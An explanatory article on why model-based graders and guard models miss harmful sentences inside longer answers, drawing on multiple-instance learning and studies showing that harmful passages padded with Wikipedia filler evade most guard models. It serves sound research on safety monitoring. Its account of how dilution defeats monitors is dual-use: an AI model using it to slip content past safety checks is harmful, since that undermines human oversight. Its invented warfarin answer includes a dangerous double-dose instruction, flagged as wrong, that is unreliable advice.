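# Why model-based graders miss harms at the level of single sentences

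## What a grader does and what it means to miss one sentence

A grader is an AI model that scores or labels the output of another AI model. Developers use graders to block unsafe answers before anyone reads them, to compare systems, and to produce the scores that newer models learn from. The practice has spread quickly because expert readers are slow and expensive. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 7 studies of it from 2024 and 81 from 2025. Graders often reach the same overall verdict as human experts but still miss the sentence that makes an answer harmful.

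A small invented case shows how. A person who takes warfarin, a drug that helps prevent blood clots, forgot yesterday's tablet and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot answers:

> 1. Warfarin helps to stop blood clots from forming.
> 2. You will usually take it once a day, at the same time each day.
> 3. You can take it with food or without.
> 4. Regular blood tests show whether your dose is right.
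> 5. Once your dose is stable, a test every 12 weeks is usually enough.
> 6. Write down any dose you miss.
> 7. If you forgot yesterday's tablet, take two today to make up for it.
> 8. If you often miss doses, ask your warfarin clinic for advice.
> 9. Avoid cranberry juice and large amounts of alcohol.
> 10. Get urgent advice if you notice unexplained bruising or nosebleeds.

Nine of these sentences match the guidance in *Warfarin*, a page for patients from Britain's National Health Service. Sentence 7 contradicts the page's guidance that someone who remembers a missed dose only the next day should skip it and take that day's dose as usual. An extra dose can be dangerous, and the drug's main side effect is bleeding. Sentence 7 is also the one the person is most likely to act on, since the other nine are mostly background.

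### Three kinds of grader

A guard model is a grader trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 receives the question, the answer and a list of forbidden categories. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of its output must read "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The output does not identify the offending passage. One default category, S6, forbids specialized medical advice, whether or not it is correct. Llama Guard 4 could therefore return "unsafe" and "S6" both for the warfarin answer and for a corrected answer that tells the person to skip the missed tablet, so the label alone would not show whether sentence 7 contributed to the verdict.

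Guard models also differ in what they cover. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model with a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. None of the model's eight categories for answers mentions medical advice, so a mistaken dosing instruction doesn't clearly fit any of them.

A general-purpose model can also act as a grader by following written instructions, usually a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark works this way. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with physician-written criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The paper quotes one criterion that fits the warfarin answer exactly and takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose after a missed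 one. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks the answer against one criterion at a time. The final score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the most an answer could earn.

Suppose the rest of the rubric offers 5 points for mentioning blood tests, 4 for advising the person to note missed doses, 5 for naming the clinic and 6 for telling the person to skip the missed dose. The warfarin answer earns 14 of these 20 points and loses 8, for a score of 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. A grader that overlooks sentence 7 awards 70 percent. An attentive grader would also award 70 percent if its rubric had no penalty for double doses.

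GPT-4.1 checked some of the Google summaries against the general criterion that an answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4 percent passed. Yet where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, the same model, when asked about that claim, found it in 28 percent of the summaries that had passed the general check. Some of the gap may arise because the physicians' criteria cover more than factual error, and Agnoli and colleagues had no clinicians recheck the individual flags.

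A critique model writes out specific problems with an answer instead of only scoring it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) presents OpenAI's CriticGPT, which takes a question and an answer, usually code, and attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer. A good critique of the warfarin answer would quote sentence 7 and explain the risk of bleeding.

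### Verdicts, spans and how to count them

A response-level verdict is one score or label for a whole response, such as "unsafe" or 30 percent. A span is a marked stretch of text inside the response, from a few words to a few sentences. Localization means pointing to the span that contains the harm or error. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) record each span's start, end and problem category, and optionally a reason.

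Suppose researchers score a grader on 100 answers, 10 of which are harmful. The base rate, or the share of graded items that are harmful, is 10 percent. The grader flags 12 answers, 8 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the grader flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), or 0.73. A grader cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, because precision would be very low, or by flagging only the one case it rates most likely to be harmful, because recall would be very low.

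Grading by the sentence is harder than grading whole answers, even at the same error rates, because the base rate of harm is lower. If each of the 100 answers has ten sentences, and each of the 10 harmful answers contains one harmful sentence, then 10 percent of the answers are harmful but only 1 percent of the sentences are. A grader that catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 2 percent of the sound ones raises about 2 false alarms, and its precision is about 0.85. With the same error rates on sentences, it raises about 20 false alarms, and its precision falls to about a third.

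Two readers marking spans seldom choose exactly the same characters, so Kasner and colleagues give partial credit for overlap. If an expert marks "take two today to make up for it" (32 characters) and the grader marks the whole of sentence 7 (67 characters), the grader has covered everything the expert marked, so recall is 1. Only 32 of the grader's 67 characters fall inside the expert's span, so precision is 0.48 and F1 is 0.65.

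### How well whole-response grading works

Model-based graders perform fairly well by the usual measures. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies and, for 13 of them, compared how often the grader and human experts agreed. Agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Graders did better where the task was narrow and the rubric explicit. A panel of four models reached 0.96 on multiple-choice questions drawn from clinical guidelines, while grading of mental-health counseling reached 0.73. One of the 13 studies, with agreement of 0.89, checked 13,290 separate propositions from hospital summaries rather than whole answers. Much of the evidence comes from older models, since GPT-4o was the most common grader in the review.

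Raw agreement flatters a grader when one label dominates. In the table above, the grader and the truth agree on 94 answers in 100. But a grader that labels everything "safe" agrees on 90, and its recall is zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader in the table flags 12 percent of answers, and 10 percent of all answers are harmful. If it placed its flags at random, it would correctly flag 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2 percent of all answers and correctly pass 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.804. Observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. The grader that always returns "safe" has a kappa of 0.

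Across 10 studies that reported kappa, Li and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. These are partly different studies from the 13 above, so the difference between the two medians does not measure the effect of correcting for chance. One study reported both figures for the same data, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. The drop was much larger when Agnoli and colleagues compared a simple rule-based program with human coders on one property of web pages. The two agreed 86 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.26 because most of the pages had the property. Harmful answers are usually rare, so high raw agreement on safety may mostly reflect agreement about harmless answers.

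The choice of experts also matters, because experts disagree with one another and a fair test has to allow for that. In one study in the review, a grader matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but the majority only 51 percent of the time.

HealthBench's own validation uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows the same protocol, explains that this counts both labels equally, however rare one of them is. On this measure, the grader in the table would score 0.85, and the grader that always returns "safe" would score 0.47. Agnoli and colleagues reran the comparison on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who had scored 0.681 against one another. That is a strong result, but the validation covers 34 criteria that many conversations share, whereas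 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria in the Google study belonged to one conversation each.

Results for guard models are more uneven. The Qwen Team report average F1 scores on seven English test sets of whole responses. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.84 when they chose the better of its two settings for each test set. Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.68, with scores on individual test sets ranging from 0.43 to 0.89.

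### Three ways to miss

All of these figures are response-level metrics, which count only one kind of failure, a wrong verdict. For example, the guard model labels the warfarin answer "safe", or the rubric grader awards it 70 percent.

A grader can also reach the right verdict and cite the wrong passage. Suppose a critique model calls the warfarin answer harmful and quotes sentence 5, objecting that 12 weeks is too long between blood tests. This grader earns full marks on a response-level metric, although it objected to a sound sentence and missed the dangerous one. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured something close to this in mathematics and logic. They gave critique models wrong solutions together with correct reference solutions, so the verdict was never in doubt, and asked them to quote the faulty sentences. The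 best model, GPT-5.2, quoted a sentence within five sentences of a true error in 57 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 22 to 27 percent. Other models had marked the true errors, so some quotations counted as misses may point to real errors that were never marked. But the five-sentence allowance is generous, since in the warfarin answer it would accept any sentence except the first.

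The remaining failure is to find one harm and miss another. If sentence 9 is changed to recommend St John's wort, a herbal remedy that the NHS tells people on warfarin not to take, a critique that quotes only sentence 7 has the right verdict and a correct passage, but its recall over harmful sentences is one half. Someone who trusts the critique and fixes only sentence 7 will send out an answer that can still hurt the reader. When McAleese and colleagues had people rate critiques of code, one rating recorded whether the critique caught a particular bug that the researchers had specified beforehand, and a separate one recorded whether it left out any clear and severe problem.

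Location matters for repair because a model or an editor can correct sentence 7 only after somebody has identified it. Maniparambil and colleagues cut failed mathematics solutions at the sentence a critique had flagged, then let the model continue with the critique in view. It succeeded in 9.3 percent of attempts on problems it had never solved before, against 4.3 percent when they cut at a fixed point and gave only a generic prompt to reconsider. The test had 19 such problems, and the critique supplied an explanation as well as a location. Location also matters for training. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that a response-level score assigns the same learning signal to every token, the small units of text that a model processes. A low score for the warfarin answer would therefore discourage its nine sound sentences along with sentence 7. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs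 with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had people mark the spans they liked and disliked, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewrites of the disliked ones. Human judges preferred the result to a model trained on choices between whole responses, and the marking took only 9 percent more time. Finally, location matters to the person checking the verdict. Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves, is meant to handle this situation. The reviewers who worked with CriticGPT could keep one comment and delete the next because each was tied to a quotation. A pharmacist who receives only the word "unsafe" has to read all ten sentences and work out which one, if any, led to the verdict.

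## Why a correct overall verdict does not require finding the sentence

A grader running on any model can label responses correctly without finding the harmful sentences in them, because a response-level label contains so little information. Researchers worked this out in multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labels on groups of items, without labels on the individual items.

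### One label for many sentences

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, illustrated the problem with a locksmith who has to work out what shape of key opens an office supply room. Everyone in the office has a key ring with one key that opens the room, but they hand over whole rings without pointing out the right key. The paper was about drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and perhaps only one binds to the target, but the laboratory measures only whether the molecule as a whole is active.

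In the vocabulary of the field, the ring is a bag and each key is an instance. If 1 stands for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, the standard rule is

bag label = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) used this rule to learn a description of a person from a series of pictures containing that person.

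For a grader, the response is the bag, each sentence is an instance, and "positive" means harmful. The warfarin answer is a positive bag with one positive sentence out of ten. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) treats AI answers similarly, with one label per answer. However, its instances are a model's internal states at each token, and it combines them by taking maximums rather than averages.

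A "safe" label on a ten-sentence response means that every sentence is harmless, while a "harmful" label means only that at least one is harmful, which leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of harmful and harmless sentences. A grader that learns from such labels has to infer which sentences are harmful by comparing many responses.

Dietterich and colleagues wanted a rule that would identify instances, the individual shapes that bind. But their headline result, 89 percent accuracy in predicting which molecules smell of musk, was for whole molecules, because nobody knew the correct labels for individual shapes. Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, found that most later work also measured performance on bags, even when the goal was to label instances. Evaluations of graders have the same problem when experts have labeled whole responses but nobody has marked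 the spans.

### Accuracy on responses and accuracy on sentences

Mistakes on individual sentences affect the verdict differently in harmful and harmless responses. In a harmful response, a grader that flags one harmful sentence reaches the right verdict, even if it misjudges all the others. It can even miss the only harmful sentence and still be right if it wrongly flags a harmless one, as *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out. In a harmless response, a single false alarm makes the verdict wrong. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) give an extreme case in *Multiple Instance Learning*. A classifier that errs on 1 percent of the instances in every negative bag (here, the sentences in every harmless response) is 99 percent accurate on those instances but gets all those bags wrong.

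Vanwinckelen put this into formulas. Let s be the probability that a classifier correctly passes a harmless sentence, and r its recall on harmful ones. If its errors on different sentences are independent, then

P(a response with n harmless sentences and no harmful ones passes) = sⁿ

P(a response with n harmless and p harmful sentences draws a flag) = 1 − sⁿ(1 − r)ᵖ

One of Vanwinckelen's examples compares two poor classifiers. Classifier A passes 20 percent of negative instances and flags 90 percent of positive ones. Classifier B passes 70 percent and flags 20 percent. When one instance in seven is positive, A labels 30 percent of instances correctly and B labels 63 percent. Suppose the instances are grouped into equal numbers of negative and positive bags, where each negative bag holds five instances and each positive bag holds one positive and one negative. A is then expected to label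 49 percent of bags correctly and B only 30 percent. If the same instances are regrouped into negative bags of one and positive bags of six, B scores 78 percent and A scores 60. The ranking of the two classifiers reverses because the bag sizes changed, even though the classifiers stayed the same.

Vanwinckelen also compared 14 learning algorithms on data with known labels for both bags and individual items. Twenty of the datasets consist of internet newsgroup posts, in bags of 40 on average. In the positive bags, about 3.6 percent of posts are on the target topic, which is close to the proportion in a 40-sentence response with one or two harmful sentences. On the dataset about Microsoft Windows, two algorithms each labeled 63 percent of bags correctly, but one labeled 98.8 percent of individual posts correctly and the other 8.8 percent. An algorithm that flagged nothing would also have labeled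 about 98 percent of posts correctly, but the second algorithm wrongly flagged roughly nine in ten of the off-topic posts. Across the twenty datasets, the probability that an algorithm that beat another on bags also beat it on posts ranged from about 0.5, which is chance, to about 0.85.

Modern neural networks can show the same gap. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) trained several on bags of handwritten digits. They measured performance by AUROC, roughly the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. One network, TransMIL, reached 0.96 on bags but only 0.54 on instances, where 0.5 is chance. It mixes information between instances before scoring them, so the score of one instance can reflect its neighbors. Another design, Conjunctive MIL, scores each instance from its own features, then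 weighs the scores against one another. It reached 0.95 on both bags and instances. Language models also mix information between sentences, which is useful because the meaning of a sentence such as "take two today" depends on what surrounds it.

A comparison on medical text gives weaker support for the same conclusion. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of false medical statements, including one of their own that breaks a text into linked pairs of medical terms and checks each pair. Their detector ranked second of five on response-level F1, with 0.609. On 295 statements with one planted error each, the pair it ranked as most suspect overlapped the error 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for a randomly chosen pair. In about four cases in ten, it never extracted a pair that covered the error. A simpler method that checked each clause against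 the evidence located the error 62.0 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent by chance, and two other methods also clearly beat chance. However, an F1 of 0.609 is modest, since a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667 on a test set where half the items were false. Chen and colleagues also measured detection and localization on different data, so their results are only weak evidence that a very good detector can fail to locate the error.

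### How other cues can produce the right verdict

Harmful responses tend to differ from harmless ones in more than the harmful sentence. The user's question and the topic help predict the label, since some people who receive dangerous instructions asked for them. Refusals are usually safe, and bad advice may have a more careless tone than good advice. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a similar effect in photographs. Bears appear in forests more often than in nightclubs, so the trees in the background help a program decide whether a picture contains a bear. Using the trees makes the program more accurate on whole pictures, but it can make it less accurate on parts of pictures, because it may label the trees themselves as bear.

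The small invented dataset below shows how a grader can come to rely on such a cue. The first six answers are the training data, and answers 7 and 8 arrive later.

| Answer | The person's question | Refuses, or refers the person to a clinician | Contains a harmful sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which foods should I avoid on warfarin? | Yes | No | Safe |
| 2 | How often do I need a blood test? | Yes | No | Safe |
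| 3 | How can I get more sleeping pills than my doctor allows? | Yes | No | Safe |
| 4 | Can I stop warfarin while I am on holiday? | No | Yes | Harmful |
| 5 | Can I share my tablets with my brother? | No | Yes | Harmful |
| 6 | How can I get more sleeping pills than my doctor allows? | No | Yes | Harmful |
| 7 | I forgot yesterday's warfarin. What should I do? | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
| 8 | I forgot yesterday's warfarin. What should I do? | No | No | Safe |

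The rule "harmful unless the answer refuses or refers the person to a clinician" gives the correct label for all six training answers, and so does the rule developers want, "harmful if any sentence is harmful". Training on these six labels rewards both rules equally, but the first is easier to learn because spotting a referral takes no medical knowledge.

Answer 7 is the ten-sentence warfarin answer with the instruction to take a double dose. Its eighth sentence refers the person to the warfarin clinic, so the shortcut labels it "safe". Answer 8 is, in full, "Skip it and take today's dose as usual." This advice is sound but includes no referral, so the shortcut labels it "harmful".

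A response-level test would expose the shortcut only if it contained enough answers like these two. Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and only 5 of the harmful ones include a referral. All the safe answers either refuse or include a referral. The shortcut gets 995 verdicts right without examining any dosing instructions, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 1.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested real learning algorithms for the same error. Their bags held lists of random numbers, and each positive bag contained between one and four signal items. In the training data, each negative bag contained a conspicuous marker. The marker should not have affected the label, because under the standard rule a bag is positive only because of something present in it. For the test, Raff and Holt moved the marker into the positive bags.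 Four neural network designs that had labeled every training bag correctly then labeled every test bag incorrectly. They had learned "positive unless the marker is there", which has the same form as "harmful unless there is a referral". Two designs that tie the bag's label to individual items stayed above 99 percent. Real data is rarely this extreme, because few cues are perfectly reliable in training and then reverse completely. The experiment also used random numbers rather than text, so it does not establish that any grader relies on refusals or tone.

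The risk of learning a shortcut from labels is most direct for a guard model trained on whole-response labels. A general-purpose model that follows a rubric acquired most of its abilities in other ways and may have no such shortcut. The problem with testing applies to both, because a grader can agree closely with experts on whole responses either by finding the harmful sentences or by following a good enough cue.

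### The cost of checking every sentence

One remedy is to have the grader check each sentence separately and flag the response if it flags any sentence. This makes shortcuts harder, but longer responses produce more false alarms. Splitting a text into larger chunks has the same problem.

If a checker has a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent per sentence, and its errors are independent, it will pass a clean 40-sentence response with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or 0.446. It will wrongly flag the other 55 percent of clean responses.

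Suppose that 5 percent of responses contain exactly one harmful sentence and the rest contain none. Then 1,000 responses contain 50 harmful sentences and 39,950 harmless ones. The checker flags 40 of the harmful sentences and about 799 of the harmless ones. Only 40 of its 839 flags are correct, a precision of 4.8 percent, so a reviewer reads about 21 flags for every harmful sentence found. The checker classifies about 98 percent of sentences and 47 percent of responses correctly.

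The grader flags 91 percent of harmful responses (1 − 0.98³⁹ × 0.2), though it catches only 80 percent of harmful sentences. The extra 11 points come from responses in which it misses the harmful sentence but flags a harmless one, which happens in about 5 of the 50 harmful responses.

Few developers would accept a grader that rejects half of all good answers. To flag only 5 percent of clean responses, the checker needs a false-alarm rate per sentence of

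1 − 0.95^(1/40) = 0.00128

This is about 0.13 percent, or one false alarm in 780 harmless sentences. The developer can reach this rate by raising the threshold for a flag, but the grader will then miss more harmful sentences.

How many more harmful sentences the checker misses depends on how its scores are distributed. A common simplification is that the scores of harmless and harmful sentences follow two bell curves of the same width. A recall of 80 percent at a 2 percent false-alarm rate then puts the centers of the curves 2.9 standard deviations apart, with the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the harmless center. Cutting false alarms to 0.13 percent moves the threshold to 3.02, slightly beyond the center of the harmful curve, so recall drops to 45 percent.

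A better checker can avoid the trade-off. If the curves were 5 standard deviations apart, a threshold that flagged only one in 10,000 harmless sentences would still catch 90 percent of harmful ones.

| Distance between the curves | False alarms per harmless sentence | Recall on harmful sentences | Clean responses flagged | Precision of sentence flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
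| 2.9 | 0.13% | 45% | 5% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 90% | 0.4% | 92% |

This is a demanding standard. The weaker checker already scores a harmful sentence above a harmless one in 98 percent of comparisons, and the stronger one must do so in 99.98 percent. Strong graders may reach that rate for blatant harms, but they are unlikely to reach it against expert labels for harms on which the experts themselves disagree.

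### Limits of the argument

The 55 percent figure assumes that errors on different sentences are independent, and Carbonneau and colleagues note that the instances in real bags rarely are. A grader that misreads the topic of an answer, for example, may wrongly flag several of its sentences at once. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, a clean 40-sentence response gets 0.8 wrong flags on average, however they are distributed. If no response got more than one, the checker would flag 80 percent of clean responses. If wrong flags always came in groups of five, it would flag 16 percent, and if it always flagged either every sentence of a clean response or none, it would flag 2 percent. Clustering can therefore greatly reduce the share of clean responses that are flagged, but it doesn't change the precision of sentence flags, which stays at 4.8 percent because it depends only on the total numbers of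 right and wrong flags.

Vanwinckelen shows that a classifier that labels every possible bag correctly must also label every instance correctly, because a bag can contain just one instance. A grader that was never wrong about any response, including one-sentence responses, could therefore locate harm perfectly if it were given the sentences one at a time. The gap between accuracy on overall verdicts and accuracy on locating harm exists because graders are imperfect and test sets contain only some of the possible responses. It should narrow as test sets include more answers like numbers 7 and 8 above.

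The standard rule doesn't always fit. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a picture of a traffic jam, in which no single car makes the jam. Similarly, an answer can be harmful because it recommends paracetamol in one sentence and a cold remedy that also contains it in another, so that the total dose is too high. Other errors cover the whole answer. Chen and colleagues also had three language models mark spans in 40 naturally occurring false answers about medical research. A human expert reviewed 18 of these and fully accepted only one. Most of the answers reversed the conclusion of the research, so there was no particular phrase to mark. For harms like these, failing to point to one sentence is not necessarily a fault in the grader.

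A grader can therefore miss harmful sentences, but we can't tell from this argument how often it does. It may not use a cue even when the cue predicts the label, and a grader with enough medical knowledge may find the double dose every time. A grader that agrees with experts on 95 percent of responses could be locating nearly all of the harmful sentences or very few of them. To find out, someone has to place known harmful sentences in responses and check whether the grader finds them.

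## Experiments that place a harmful passage in longer harmless text

Researchers can hide a harmful passage in harmless text and check whether a grader finds it. Graders usually miss more of these passages as the harmless text gets longer. In one large test, guard models caught an average of 73 percent of harmful passages in texts of about 250 words, and 23 percent in texts of about 32,000 words.

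Adding harmless text makes an answer longer and also dilutes the harmful part, which becomes a smaller share of the whole. The instruction to take a double dose makes up 13 percent of the 100-word warfarin answer, but would make up only 1.3 percent of a 1,000-word answer. If length causes graders to miss harms, a model built for longer texts should miss fewer of them. If dilution is the cause, a grader could process long texts without difficulty and still miss the harmful sentence.

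### Picking harmful sentences out of a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested localization directly in *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025). They gave small versions of LLaMA-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral (7 to 8 billion parameters) numbered lists that mixed neutral sentences with hateful, offensive or toxic ones, and asked for the numbers of the harmful sentences. They separately varied the length of the list (from 600 to 30,000 tokens), the share of harmful sentences (from 1 to 50 percent), their position, and whether the harm was explicit or implied.

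When the models were given each sentence alone, recall was above 85 percent in six of the nine combinations of model and type of harm, and LLaMA caught 98 percent of toxic sentences. When the sentences were in lists, the models found only some of the harmful ones, and recall fell as the lists grew longer or as harmful sentences made up a smaller share of them.

Part of this contrast comes from how often the models flagged single sentences. LLaMA flagged 76 percent of the sentences in the hate-speech test, although only half were harmful. It caught 92 percent of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged about 60 percent of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 63 sentences in a list of 100 that contained 10 hateful ones. In the lists, however, the models flagged roughly as many sentences as were harmful. A model that cuts its flags from 63 to about 10 will probably drop some correct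 ones, even if it can tell hateful sentences from harmless ones as well as before.

The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones. Suppose ten sentences in a list of 100 are hateful, and a model flags ten, five of them correctly. Its count is perfect, but its recall and precision are both 50 percent. A model that picked ten sentences at random would also have a perfect count, and on average it would find one hateful sentence. A general impression of how hostile a text is may be enough for a good count, just as it may be enough for a correct verdict on a whole response.

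In another experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added neutral ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Both precision and recall fell. The smaller proportion of harmful sentences would by itself have reduced precision but not recall, so the fall in recall is better evidence that the models missed more of the harm.

Implied harm was harder to find than explicit harm. When Qwen judged sentences in isolation, it caught 87 percent of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59 percent of implicitly offensive ones. The same pattern appeared in the lists. The double-dose instruction also has no alarming words, although recognizing its harm takes medical knowledge rather than the ability to detect insults.

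Consecutive sentences in these lists are unrelated, unlike those in ordinary answers. The task could be harder because a sentence has no useful context, or easier because each one is numbered and complete in itself.

### Hiding a passage from guard models

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a much larger test on guard models. They took harmful and harmless prompts and responses from 17 public safety test sets and surrounded each with text from English Wikipedia until the total reached a set length between 256 and 32,768 words. The guard models then classified each full text as usual. The added text was harmless, so the correct classification was the same at every length.

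This test measures a guard model's verdict on the whole text, not whether the model can locate the harmful passage. But since the rest of the text is harmless, a model that returns "safe" has missed the only harm in it.

Chen, Wu and Hu tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results. Average recall on harmful texts was 73 percent at 256 words, 61 percent at 1,024, 44 percent at 4,096 and 23 percent at 32,768. Seven of the 15 show how much the models differed:

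| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | At 1,024 | At 4,096 | At 32,768 | Harmless texts passed, at 256 and 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 81%, 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 67%, 78% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88% | 78% | 63% | 45% | 82%, 89% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% | 85%, 95% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 93%, 99% |
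| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% | 84%, 57% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 96%, 100% |

The share of harmless texts that the guard models correctly passed rose by only 1.3 points on average, but it rose in some sets of results and fell in others. In 11 of the 15 sets, the guard model passed more harmless texts at the greatest length than at the shortest. These models had become more likely to answer "safe" as the texts got longer, and ShieldGemma labeled every one of the longest texts "safe".

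WildGuard and another model, NemotronGuard V3, wrongly flagged more harmless texts for a different reason. For 36 to 40 percent of the longest texts, their output didn't follow the required format, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted each such output as a wrong verdict. Malformed output is less dangerous than a mistaken "safe" verdict, because software can detect it and send the text to a person.

The drift toward "safe" suggests that developers could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold for a flag. If Qwen3Guard's scores for harmless and harmful texts follow two bell curves of the same width, its strict results imply that the centers are 2.2 standard deviations apart at 256 words and 1.2 apart at 32,768. Lowering the threshold for the longest texts until the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless ones, as it does at 256 words, would then raise recall from 33 to about 59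 percent, still far below the 88 percent at 256 words. On this assumption, roughly half of the fall in recall comes from the drift toward "safe", and the rest from a weaker ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

A model can avoid large losses of recall. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points over the whole range, only 5 of them by 16,384 words. It was the largest model in the test, but size alone does not explain the result, because the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 lost 48 points and the much smaller PolyGuard still had a recall of 74 percent at 16,384 words. Having a model write out its reasoning is also not enough to prevent large losses, since GuardReasoner does so and lost 44 points.

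Results on short texts were also a poor guide to results on long ones. At 256 words, WildGuard had slightly higher recall than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, but at 4,096 words it detected only 14 percent of the harmful texts, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detected 81 percent.

### Separating dilution from length

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of texts entirely from copies of the harmful passage, so the texts grew longer without being diluted. Average recall on these texts fell from 85 percent at the shortest length to 67.5 percent at the longest, a loss of about 18 points. With Wikipedia filler, it fell from 76 to 25 percent, a loss of 51 points. If length alone caused the misses, the two losses should have been similar. By simple subtraction, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points.

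Recall also fell as the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text. For responses, recall was 83.5 percent when the passage made up at least half of the text and 33.6 percent when it made up less than 0.5 percent. Attention to the harmful passage, measured inside six of the guard models, also shrank as the filler grew, which is consistent with this account.

However, repeating a passage also gives the guard model more chances to detect it. A 100-word passage appears once in a diluted text of 32,768 words, but about 327 times in a text made of copies. Even if the model had only a 1 percent chance of detecting each copy, independently of the others, it would have a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one. The control shows that length alone does not disable most guard models. It can't show whether they miss the diluted passage because the share of harmful text is small or because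 the passage appears only once.

The numbered lists offer another way to separate the explanations, because Ghorbanpour and Fraser could vary the share of harmful sentences and the length of the list independently. Recall rose with the share of harmful sentences and fell as the lists grew longer. Length therefore seems to matter more when a model has to list every harmful sentence than when it only has to decide whether there is one.

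Domhan and Zhu's study of machine translation, *Same evaluation, more tokens*, supports this. They asked language models to mark the error spans in translations and give the category and severity of each error. The models graded the same translations in segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average), as whole documents (507 tokens), and in groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The longer inputs added translated text with its own errors rather than filler, so the share of faulty text stayed about the same.

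The models nevertheless marked fewer errors in the longer pieces. Judging by its processing times and rates, DeepSeek-V3 marked about 73,000 spans when it graded one document at a time and about 37,000 when it graded the same documents in groups of five. Qwen2.5-32B's count fell from about 64,000 to 23,000, and dilution can't easily explain either drop.

Domhan and Zhu suggest that the models seldom write replies as long as a full list of a document's errors. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded whole documents, its lists of errors averaged about 300 tokens. When it graded the same documents segment by segment, the combined lists averaged about 1,000 tokens. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99 percent of replies were shorter than 516 tokens.

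When a grader marks fewer errors, some of the missing marks may have been false alarms, so Domhan and Zhu also checked how often each grader ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as human experts. With five documents at a time instead of one, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 82.0 to 72.6 percent, while Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 72 percent even though it marked far fewer errors. A grader can therefore lose most of its error marks, a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct the translations, without getting worse at comparing systems overall.

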